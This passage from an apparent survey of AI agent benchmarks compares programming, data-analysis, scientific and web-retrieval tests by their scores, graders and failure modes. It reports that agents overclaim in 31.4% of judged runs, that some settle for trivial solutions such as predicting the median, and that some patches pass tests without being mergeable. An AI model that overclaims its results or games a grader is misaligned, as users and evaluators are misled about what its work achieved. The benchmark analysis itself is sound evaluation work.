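| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | new, harder tasks in seven domains |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 repaired |
| 4.1 | by December 2026 | 66 | updated graders |

Of the versions in this table released after 2.0, only 3.0 is a new test in the ordinary sense. Version 2.1 fixed faults in existing tasks. According to the release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026), nine tasks no longer worked properly because something they relied on online had changed, and eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In another, the instructions asked for one database language and the tests expected a different one. The fixes raised Claude Opus 4.6's score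 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, by 12.1%, with no change to the model.

By the summer, leading models had similar scores on version 2.1. The Terminal-Bench team had already started on a harder version in March, aiming for the best models to solve at most 30% of its tasks at release. Version 3.0 came close, with a top score of 34.4%. The Terminal-Bench announcement of version 3.0 compares six models on both versions. Their scores ranged from 74.6% to 83.8% on 2.1 and from 14.3% to 33.8% on 3.0, and Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Version 3.0 also covers work well outside programming, with agents submitting mechanical designs, music scores and formal proofs as well as code.

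Version 4.0 followed four weeks later, but its number is misleading, since it added no tasks. The Terminal-Bench team now changes the first digit whenever evaluators have to rerun their agents, and the second when they only have to regrade old runs. Version 4.0 gave agents a flat limit of eight hours per task, so that slow machines would no longer cause failures. It also removed four tasks, two because they were saturated, meaning that every current model from every major family had solved them in all five attempts, and two because solutions had appeared in public.

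Even so, this benchmark is also becoming easier for new models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% on version 4 in a comparison from September 10, six weeks after the best model had scored 34.4% on version 3. Most of that rise came from newer models rather than the repairs, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on both versions, went only from 34.4% to 37.3%, possibly with different scaffolds.

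The scaffold also affects these scores. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 83.4% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's developers.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

A project's maintainer, the developer who decides what goes into it, would reject some patches that pass every test. In the file-size example, the only fail-to-pass test uses "5kb", so an agent could pass all three tests by adding a line that only converts "kb" to "KB". But "5mb" would still crash, and the user had asked for lower-case units in general.

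METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. It estimates in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would not merge about half of them, even after allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. At that rate, an agent that scored 60% would have produced acceptable fixes for about 30% of the issues. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on what the agents could do, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments.

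FrontierCode tries to grade this directly. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the first version in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain that maintainers of the projects wrote the tasks and the criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Hidden tests still check whether the code works. Other checks cover things that hidden tests miss:

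- The grader runs the agent's own new tests on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there cannot detect the fault.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change.
- A language model reads the patch and judges whether it follows the project's conventions.

Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the change. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the remaining points, so a patch with good tests but poor style might score 0.7.

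One published FrontierCode task shows how far its grading can depart from passing tests. The agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, but the solution fails a blocker because if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its output, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer's concern is reasonable, but the fix would take a minute after a review comment. A zero on FrontierCode can therefore reflect a much milder fault than a zero on SWE-bench.

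Version 2.0, released on October 27, 2026, has larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also puts more weight on thoroughness, which here means meeting conditions that the agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug and a neighboring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The prompt for Terminal-Bench's NetworkX task, by contrast, states which inputs matter, which features to leave out and how the grader works.

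Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in the launch results, 45.5%. Failing patches score zero and no patch scores above one, so the model must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its runs.

One reason for caution about these figures is that the 132 tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but keeps outsiders from checking whether the blockers are fair. However, Lu and colleagues had each author try to cheat the criteria, and then try to write a valid solution that the criteria would wrongly reject, which should have removed the worst errors. Another reason is that Cognition competes with the companies whose models it ranks, but its own model does badly on version 2.0, so favoritism is not an obvious worry.

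### Where scores stand

| Benchmark | Recent high score | Scaffold | Date | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | about 90% (GPT-4o) | none | 2024 | worn out |
| MBPP | | | | worn out |
| LiveCodeBench | about 90% | none | late 2025 | nearly worn out |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) | varies | June 2026 | worn out |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% (Kimi K2.7 Code, not the best model) | mini-swe-agent | 2026 | in use |
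| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 91.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Terminus 2 | September 2026 | worn out |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | probably mini-swe-agent | September 2026 | in use |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | varies by model | October 2026 | in use |

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Cognition's table has the same version 2.1 scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so its version 4 scores probably also come from Artificial Analysis, which runs that version with mini-swe-agent.

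Cognition's two posts also let readers follow the same models across several programming benchmarks. Cognition built its own model, SWE-2, by further training Kimi K3.

| Model | DeepSWE | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% | 89.9% | 42.8% | 57.9% |
| SWE-2 | 73.0% | 50.0% | 92.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 44.2% | 88.3% | 17.7% | 21.5% |

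SWE-2 appears to match or nearly match GPT-6 Astra on the first three benchmarks, but it scores about half as much on the last two. Terminal-Bench 4 has 66 tasks, which gives a score a standard error of about 6 points, so chance can't explain a 30-point gap. A ceiling can't explain all the similar scores on the first three benchmarks, because both models scored only around 50% on FrontierCode 1.1. SWE-2's developers may have tuned it, deliberately or not, towards the kinds of task in the older benchmarks. The newer tasks may also require a skill that the older ones barely tested, such as working out what the user left unsaid. These scores aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

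A good result on one programming benchmark is weak evidence of a good result on another, even when the two share a name and a developer. It is probably no better as evidence about chemistry questions or web search. But the results of the two newest benchmarks agree for these three models, although one grades finished jobs in a terminal and the other grades patches by a maintainer's standards. GPT-6 Astra seems to have some advantage over SWE-2 that helps with both.

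## Data analysis and scientific computing benchmarks

In a data-analysis task, an agent writes code to learn something from a data set, and often nobody needs the code afterwards. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide what to grade. They can check the final number, measure how well a predictive model works, compare the agent's analytical choices with those of experts, or run the program against tests. These benchmarks differ mainly in what they grade, so a mistake that reduces an agent's score to zero on one may have no effect on another.

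### Final answers

*InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents DABench, a set of 257 questions about 52 data files. The files come from GitHub, and GPT-4 wrote the questions, along with rules about the method and answer format meant to leave only one correct response. OpenAI's data-analysis agent answered each question three times, and the researchers kept an answer only if all three attempts agreed. Human experts then rejected about 15% of the material, for reasons such as wrong answers or rules that were too loose.

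Here is an invented task of this kind. A file called `plots.csv` records how much fertilizer six plots of land received and how much grain they produced:

| plot | fertilizer (kg) | yield (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | |
| B | 10 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 30 | 3 |
| E | 40 | 5 |
| F | 50 | |

The question is: "What is the Pearson correlation between fertilizer and yield? Leave out plots with no recorded yield. Reply with @correlation[r], where r has two decimal places." Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent loads the table, prints it, sees the two blanks and runs this code:

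```python
import pandas as pd

plots = pd.read_csv("plots.csv")
known = plots.dropna(subset=["yield"])
r = known["fertilizer"].corr(known["yield"])
print(f"@correlation[{r:.2f}]")
```

Four plots remain, with means of 25 kg of fertilizer and 3.5 tonnes of grain. Multiplying each plot's two deviations from these means and adding the products gives 40. The squared deviations add up to 500 for fertilizer and 5 for yield, so

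r = 40 / √(500 × 5) = 40 / 50 = 0.80

When the agent submits @correlation[0.80], the grader extracts the number and compares it with the stored answer. In the original tests, GPT-3.5 first rewrote each response in the required format, because most models did not follow it exactly.

Now suppose that the question gives no instruction about the blanks. If they mean that nobody weighed the harvest, it is reasonable to leave those plots out. But if they mean that nothing grew, the yields were zero and all six plots count. The products still add up to 40, but the squared deviations now add up to 1,750 and 21.33:

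r = 40 / √(1,750 × 21.33) = 0.21

A correlation of 0.80 suggests that more fertilizer goes with more grain. Counting the crop failures, which occurred both with no fertilizer and with the most, gives a correlation of 0.21. The file doesn't show which interpretation is right, so a careful analyst would ask or report both numbers.

If the stored answer is 0.80, an agent that counts the blanks as zeros fails, however well it explains its reasoning. An agent that never notices the blanks passes, because pandas, the Python library used above, skips missing values when it calculates a correlation. DABench avoids this unfairness by stating in the question how to handle the data. One published example, about ship passengers' family sizes and fares, forbids any further data cleaning. Such instructions leave only one correct answer, but they remove the decision that a human analyst would find hardest.

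Hu and colleagues considered using a model to grade open-ended answers. In a pilot, GPT-4's grades matched those of human experts only 67% of the time, so the researchers kept to fixed answer formats. They also left out charts, which are difficult to compare with a stored answer.

GPT-4 had the best original score on DABench, 79.0%. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in DABench and tested newer models on the corrected version. The benchmark is evidently saturated, since Kimi K2 Instruct led with 92.8% and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 92.3%, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 89.5%.

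Other questions with a single stored answer are much harder. Nie and colleagues also ran DABStep, whose hard questions require multi-step reasoning across financial data files. GPT-4o answered 7.4% of these correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 37.0%, although the two models were less than a point apart on DABench. A good DABench score is therefore poor evidence of skill at longer analyses, even in the same domain with a similar grader. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) reports a best pass@1 of 57% on 104 queries over 17 datasets. Wrong plans or faulty implementations caused 90% of the failures, and few came from choosing the wrong data.

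*DSBench* (Jing et al., 2024) takes its 466 analysis questions from ModelOff, a financial-modeling contest for Excel users. A language model judges whether the agent's answer means the same as the stored one. The most accurate agent, GPT-4o running in the AutoGen scaffold, scored 34.1%, compared with 64.1% for people on a sample of ten contests. The survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) notes that DABench and DSBench both mostly compare an agent's result closely with a reference solution, so the problem of the blank yields applies to both.

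### Predictive models

DSBench also includes 74 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a data set. Here the agent trains a model and submits predictions for data whose outcomes it cannot see. The competitions use 18 different metrics, so Jing and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

(p − b) / (g − b)

where p is the agent's result, b is a baseline and g is the best known result. If the baseline accuracy is 70%, the best is 90% and the agent reaches 80%, it scores 0.5. Negative values count as zero. The best agent, GPT-4 in AutoGen, averaged 45.5 on a scale of 100 (the paper's abstract gives 34.7, which is GPT-4o's score). Code from human contestants averaged 65.0 on the 22 competitions where it still ran.

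This scale gives credit for partial success. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. Its score is instead the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal against the original human entrants. The best agent at release, o1-preview with a machine learning scaffold called AIDE, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. Nie and colleagues used a smaller, easier version with a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each won medals in five of its 22 competitions (22.7%), and would probably do better with a specialized scaffold.

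Agents often write code that works but isn't good enough to win a medal. On a set of harder and mostly newer competitions, GPT-5.1 made a valid submission 85.7% of the time but won a medal only 4.8% of the time. Nie and colleagues found that agents tended to settle for the first solution that ran. For example, an agent might predict the median value for every case instead of training a model on the images it had.

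Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that medals still separated the best of 27 models from one another on MLE-bench. About 11% of the runs beat the gold-medal standard without earning extra credit, but Dong and colleagues favor graded credit mainly for benchmarks where pass-or-fail scores no longer separate the leading models.

### An analyst's choices

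*BLADE* (Gu, Shang et al., 2024) comes closest to solving the problem of how to grade an analysis when several choices are defensible. It uses 12 datasets with research questions, such as whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Eleven experts analyzed the data independently, then judged one another's choices and others generated by GPT-4. The answer key combines 536 decisions that passed this review. The experts agreed on 75% of their own data transformations, but on only 27% of GPT-4's.

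An agent submits a list of variables, a function that transforms the table, and a statistical model. The grader uses a language model to compare the variables and statistical models with the experts' versions. It scores transformations partly by the values in the resulting columns, so two differently written programs that produce the same column both get credit. In the fertilizer example, the answer key could include both leaving out the blank plots and counting them as zero, if the experts considered both justifiable.

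The score combines precision (how well the agent's choices match those in the key) with coverage (how much of the key the agent finds in ten runs). GPT-4o had the best combined score, 44.8 out of 100, when it could explore the data in a notebook. Coverage was especially low. When answering in a single reply, every language model found less than 13% of the experts' statistical models. Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that chose the same excellent analysis ten times would also have it. But repetition explains only part of the low scores, because fewer than 35% of the language models' choices of statistical model matched the key at all.

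Gu and colleagues also compared nine models' BLADE scores with their scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. Models that scored higher on HumanEval generally had higher precision on BLADE, but the relationship with coverage was weaker. Nine models provide limited evidence, but the result is consistent with programming skill helping an agent carry out an analysis more than it helps the agent think of alternatives.

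### Scientific programs and reproduced results

*SciCode* (Tian et al., 2024) is closer to the programming benchmarks. Its 80 problems come from scripts that scientists use in their work, across 16 subfields of natural science and mathematics. They are split into 338 sub-problems, each of which requires a function that later parts may use, and 65 of the main problems are kept for testing. The grader runs the code and counts a main problem as solved only if all its parts are correct, so scores fall quickly as the number of parts grows. A model with a 60% chance of getting each part right, independently, would solve a four-part problem 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time.

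Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best original score on SciCode, 4.6%. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (*HAL*) lists a high of 9.2%, or six of the 65 problems, for o3 and o4-mini. Some of the failures may be due to defects in the tasks, which cause the benchmark to underestimate models' ability, according to *SciCode-Verified* (2026).

ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks from 44 published papers in fields such as bioinformatics and geography. The agent has to write a complete Python program that, for example, trains a model or draws a map from the paper's data. The grader runs the program and checks its output against task-specific criteria, and a language model judges any figures. The best agent solved 32.4% of the tasks, with three attempts at each, when the benchmark appeared in 2024.

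CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published results. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets a paper's code and data, runs the analysis, and answers questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy on the test set. At the hardest level, it also has to install the right software and work out which commands to run. Results can vary slightly between runs, so the benchmark's developers ran the code several times and accept any number within the range they would expect from another run. The original researchers have already made all the analytical choices, so the remaining work has more in common with Terminal-Bench than with BLADE.

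| Benchmark | Tasks | Basis of the score | Best original score | Later high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DABench | 257 questions | exact answer | 79.0% (GPT-4) | 92.8% (Kimi K2 Instruct, corrected version) |
| DSBench, analysis | 466 questions | equivalent answer | 34.1% (GPT-4o) | – |
| DSBench, modeling | 74 competitions | quality of predictions | 45.5 of 100 (GPT-4) | – |
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions | Kaggle medals | 16.9% (o1-preview) | 22.7% (GPT-5.1, easier subset) |
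| BLADE | 12 datasets | match with experts' choices | 44.8 of 100 (GPT-4o) | – |
| SciCode | 80 problems | tests of the code | 4.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 9.2% (o3) |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 programs | output of the program | 32.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 33.3% (o3) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | 270 tasks over all levels | reproduced results | 21% (GPT-4o) | 77.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Princeton University has declared CORE-Bench solved because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. However, much of the rise in score came from a change of scaffold. The low scores on SciCode and ScienceAgentBench are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform, because Princeton has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard and o3 dates from April 2025.

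### Requests from working scientists

All these suites use tasks written or adapted so that a grader could score them. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses requests that people had sent to a scientific agent. The researchers work for K-Dense, the company that runs the agent. They drew 200 sessions at random from its logs and kept the 178 that all nine models would attempt. Each model received the user's first message word for word, with any attached files, in the same scaffold.

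These requests have no answer key. Three language models judged each run after opening the files the agent had produced. They rated qualities such as scientific accuracy and communication, and gave an overall score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but it was also one of the judges. The other two judges both ranked Claude Opus 5 first. The three judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order but rated the quality of the work differently. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22.2% of the runs fully successful, while the most lenient judge gave that rating to 48.9%. No human scientist rated any of the runs, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

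Every model scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges found in 31.4% of their assessments. DABench cannot detect overclaiming, because an agent that submits 0.80 for the fertilizer question gets full marks even if it adds that fertilizer caused the higher yields. BLADE doesn't assess how agents interpret results either, so an agent could get a perfect score and still overclaim.

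In K-Bench, 47.9% of runs ended without producing a file. Some requests needed only a written reply, but the judges often concluded that a file the user would have expected was missing. Programming benchmarks and Kaggle-style tasks test whether an agent delivers a working file, but they specify exactly what it should contain.

About 70% of K-Bench's requests came with files, as do the questions in the older DABench and DSBench. All nine models did worse on the longest quarter of K-Bench's requests than on the shortest, so length matters when judging how realistic a benchmark is. DSBench's introductions average about 750 words, which makes it more realistic in this respect than DABench, whose questions are brief and precise. K-Bench is also an imperfect model of scientific work, because the agents could not ask the user questions and K-Dense's customers may not be typical scientists.

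### Differences between fields

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, tested whether agents could match record results from 90 papers in Nature journals. The agent gets the paper's data and a description of the problem, but not the published method. It has four hours and no web search. The score is the relative gap

g = (m − s) / |s|

where m is the agent's result and s is the published one, with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. If the paper reports 80% accuracy and the agent reaches 84%, g is 0.05. The agent has matched the paper, which requires a g of at least 0, but has not clearly surpassed it, which requires more than 0.1. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, matching 47.8% of the papers and surpassing 17.8%.

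The median match rate of ten agents varied widely between fields:

| Field | Tasks | Median match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% |
| Cellular omics (large-scale measurements of cells) | 31 | 35.5% |
| Physical modeling | 13 | 26.9% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modeling | 14 | 17.9% |

The ten agents largely shared this order. The rank correlation between each agent's order and the overall one ranged from 0.71 to 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. This suggests that some sciences are harder for agents than others, but the evidence has weaknesses. The top field has only five tasks, and without it the range narrows to between 17.9% and 37.5%. All the agents also attempted the same tasks, so two or three unusually hard ones in a small field would lower every agent's score there. A low match rate may only mean that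 the human researchers had already come close to the best possible result.

K-Bench, which has no published record to beat, shows almost no difference between fields, with average scores in its four broad areas between 5.9 and 6.1 out of 10. The two studies divide science differently, but the comparison suggests that NatureBench's gaps between fields depend at least partly on the choice of papers.

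In 45.5% of the cases where agents matched a paper, they had turned the scientific problem into an ordinary prediction task and trained a standard kind of model. Only 8.3% of the successes came from an alternative method based on reasoning about the science. Agents that were better at machine-learning engineering, which MLE-bench tests, would therefore probably score higher in several scientific fields.

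It would probably help less with analyses that depend on specialist knowledge. Nie and colleagues wrote 90 bioinformatics tasks based on published studies, and the best model solved 43.3% of them. In a sample of failed runs from four models, 85% to 96% of each model's failures came from misunderstanding the biology or misusing specialized software. On general data-analysis questions, the same models failed mostly because of weak statistics or poor planning.

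## Web retrieval and assistant benchmarks

Most data-analysis benchmarks give the agent the file it needs. In web retrieval benchmarks, the agent must find the information first, and assistant benchmarks combine this search with reading files, interpreting images and calculating. Both kinds are meant to test reasoning. How much they do so depends largely on how much reasoning the agent needs to find the right page, because the reasoning after that is often simple.

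### GAIA

Mialon and colleagues wanted GAIA's 466 questions to be simple for people but tedious. Some come with a spreadsheet, PDF, image or recording. The question writers had to make sure the answer did not appear online in plain text. Two more people then answered each draft independently. About 68% of the drafts passed as written (47% at Level 3), and the team repaired or dropped the rest. The official leaderboard uses the 300 questions with private answers, and the other 166 are for development.

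One published Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006, which shows two astronauts, one apparently much smaller. Among the members of the smaller astronaut's NASA group who had flown by August 2023, who had spent the least time in space, and how many minutes was it? The stored answer is "White; 5876". An agent that works it out has to:

1. find the archived picture by its date;
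2. see from the image and caption that the smaller figure is Pete Conrad, reflected in Alan Bean's visor;
3. find out that Conrad belonged to NASA's second astronaut group;
4. look up the flight times of its nine members, leaving out Elliot See, who died before he could fly;
5. pick Ed White, whose only flight lasted 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes, and convert this to 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876 minutes;
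6. write the answer in the requested format.

Answering this question takes search, image understanding, reading, comparison, arithmetic and attention to instructions. None of the steps is hard by the standards of MATH or GPQA, but an agent that mistakes Bean for the smaller astronaut will look up the wrong group and calculate the wrong number. The question specifies commas as thousands separators, but the stored answer has none, so "White; 5,876" earns credit only if the grader accepts the extra comma.

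The three levels are loose categories. A published question about enrollment in a clinical trial is in Level 1, although the annotator recorded eight steps and Level 1 is supposed to stop at five. Still, the levels do track difficulty for people and for agents:

| Level | Questions | Average human time | Human score | GPT-4 with plugins (2023) | Leaderboard entry (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
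| 1 | 146 | 6.8 minutes | 93.9% | 30.3% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 245 | 10.5 minutes | 91.8% | 9.7% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 75 | 17.7 minutes | 87.3% | 0% | 87.8% |

The overall human score is 92%, which is probably a little too high. It comes from the people who checked the drafts and counts only valid questions, where at least one of the two checkers agreed with the writer, so it could not have fallen below 50%.

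In 2023, GPT-4 scored about 15% overall on GAIA, using plugins that Mialon and colleagues chose by hand for each question. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reports that a scaffold combining GPT-4o and o1-preview scored 40.53% on the private questions, which was first place at the time. By June 3, 2026, the best systems had passed the human baseline, and Hugging Face's official *GAIA Leaderboard* listed an entry at 93.36%. The leaderboard has closed its separate board for the public questions because the scores there were no longer informative. Hugging Face users have also reported several wrong answers in the public set.

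The 93.36% entry combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. GPT-5 scored only 62.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 no more than 28.5% in Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, which runs the public questions with general-purpose scaffolds. The questions are different, but a gap this large suggests that the scaffold and the combination of models account for much of the leaderboard score. That would fit with *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. The entry's label also includes "v22", so its developers may have learned from the scores of earlier versions.

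GAIA leaves out much of an assistant's work, such as posting comments or booking meetings, and its questions are more precise than most users' requests. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* describes a successor with unclear instructions, deadlines, random tool failures and other agents to work with. When the leaderboard was published, no system led on all of these, and stronger reasoning often made agents too slow for urgent tasks.

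### AssistantBench and the option not to answer

GAIA scores missing and wrong answers both as zero, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) measured missing and wrong answers separately in *AssistantBench*. They collected 214 tasks, mostly by asking people what they had recently spent several minutes looking up and having crowdworkers write variations. In one task, the agent has to find an early-morning fitness class for a visitor to New York by finding nearby gyms on a map and then checking each gym's timetable.

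The grader gives partial credit. For a number, the score is

max{0, 1 − log₁₀(larger / smaller)}

where "larger" and "smaller" are the agent's answer and the true one, in whichever order applies. If a daycare center charges $1,000 a month and the agent reports $2,000, it scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Few parents would be so forgiving.

An agent that declines to answer a task scores zero on it for accuracy. Yoran and colleagues also report the answer rate (the share of tasks the agent answers) and precision (its average score on those tasks), and accuracy is the product of the two. GPT-4 Turbo, working from memory with one example in its prompt, answered 89.5% of the test tasks with a precision of 24.8%, for an accuracy of 22.2%. In SPA, a web-browsing scaffold the researchers built, the same model had a higher precision of 30.9% but answered only 35.9% of the tasks, so its accuracy was 11.1%.

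Ranking the two by accuracy would favor the one that never opened a web page. The best system in the paper used SPA and answered from memory whenever SPA gave up, which raised accuracy to 25.2%, or 26.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a user who acts on the answers, the lower precision could easily outweigh the gain in accuracy. Precision isn't enough by itself either, since an agent could get a perfect score by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

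### BrowseComp

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark's 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. The question writers confirmed that ChatGPT could not answer them, with or without browsing.

One question asks for a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It has three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Anyone who has the title can check the authors in a few minutes, but finding it is hard because the clues leave a huge number of publications to check and no single search covers them all. One weakness of the format is that the grader will reject a second publication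 even if it fits every clue.

In OpenAI's own test, human trainers who had up to two hours per question gave up on about 71% of these questions. About 86% of the answers they did give were correct, so they solved about 25% of the questions overall. GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% at release, and OpenAI's Deep Research agent scored 51.5%.

Scores are now around 90%. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% in July 2026 but also mentions a later table that gives the model 90.4%. OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, tested four of them with four search providers. Its best result in August was 89.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%), for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a budget of 25 turns. Differences of a point or two between the leading models therefore mean little unless the search setup is the same.

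### From the live web to a fixed collection

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, which replaces the web with 100,195 saved documents to hold the search setup constant. They gave the model o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer, and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for anything missing. The final set contains 830 of the original questions. The researchers added misleading documents by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches and saving what Google returned.

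| Problem on the live web | What the fixed collection changes |
|---|---|
| Pages change or disappear | Every agent searches the same saved text |
| Sites block automated visitors | The agent never has to visit the site |
| Search engines differ, and their ranking methods are secret | Evaluators choose the search method and can vary it separately |
| People post benchmark answers online | Answers posted later cannot enter the collection |

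In a later version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) give evidence of the last problem, citing a finding that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam had leaked on Hugging Face alone. However, a fixed collection does not prevent a model from using answers it memorized in training.

With the collection fixed, a better search method can raise a model's score substantially without making the model any better at mathematics. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25, a classic method that matches keywords, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches texts by meaning. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%. With Google's search on the live web, GPT-5 scored 59.9%.

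With this control, BrowseComp-Plus doesn't test whether an agent can use a map or a booking form, and it leaves out questions whose evidence the researchers could not download or verify, which may have been the harder ones. In the main tests, agents also saw only the first 512 tokens of each search result. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Absolute scores also depend on the collection. When Chen and colleagues added more than nine million other documents, the score of the small model Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better search tool but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25.

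| Benchmark | Human score | Early model score | Later high score | Date and scaffold of the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 92% | 15% (GPT-4 with plugins) | 93.4% | June 2026, four models combined |
| AssistantBench | – | 11.1% (GPT-4 Turbo in SPA) | 26.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2024, SPA with answers from memory as a fallback |
| BrowseComp | about 25% | 1.9% (GPT-4o with browsing) | 92.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | July 2026, scaffold not standardized |
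| BrowseComp-Plus | – | 14.6% (GPT-4.1 with BM25) | 70.1% (GPT-5) | 2025, Qwen3-Embedding-8B search |

The AssistantBench and BrowseComp-Plus scores come from older models and probably understate what the best current ones can do.

### Where runs fail

An agent can fail to find the right page, fail to open or operate it, misread it, draw the wrong conclusion, or put a correct answer in the wrong form. Yoran and colleagues sorted SPA's failures on AssistantBench's 33 development tasks by hand. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

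- In 11 cases the agent took a route that would never have reached the answer.
- In 7 it could not use the page properly, for example by clicking on the right element.
- In 5 it crashed.
- In 1 it saw the correct answer but did not return it.
- In 6 it gave a wrong answer.

So search or access problems caused 23 of the 30 failures. Misreading and bad inference could explain at most the six wrong answers, and the analysis doesn't separate the two. Similarly, 80% of errors by models that could only query a search engine came from not retrieving the relevant information. In over a third of those cases, the answer required a tool on a website, such as a map that gives distances, so better reasoning about the search results would not have helped.

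These agents date from 2024, and newer ones are surely better at using web pages, but technical failures still occur. In Starace's GAIA tests, 348 of 6,255 planned runs did not finish. A software defect caused most of these failures, and overlong inputs, content filters and page limits on PDFs caused others.

BrowseComp-Plus allows a more direct test, because evaluators can skip the search and give the model all the evidence. Chen and colleagues did this with two models:

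| Model | BM25 search | Qwen3-Embedding-8B search | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given the right documents. Annotators confirmed that the documents contained enough evidence to answer the other 6.5%, so those errors were failures of inference. The test somewhat overstates the models' ability, because it also removes the misleading documents that a searching agent has to reject.

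BrowseComp may partly measure reasoning, because deciding what to search for next, or when to abandon a lead, requires it. With the same search tool, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% at low reasoning effort and 34.6% at high effort. Its searches per question also rose from about 2 to 24, so the gain may come from better thinking or just from more searching. The number of searches can't be the whole explanation, because the larger gpt-oss-120B scored 42.9% at high effort with only 18 searches per question.

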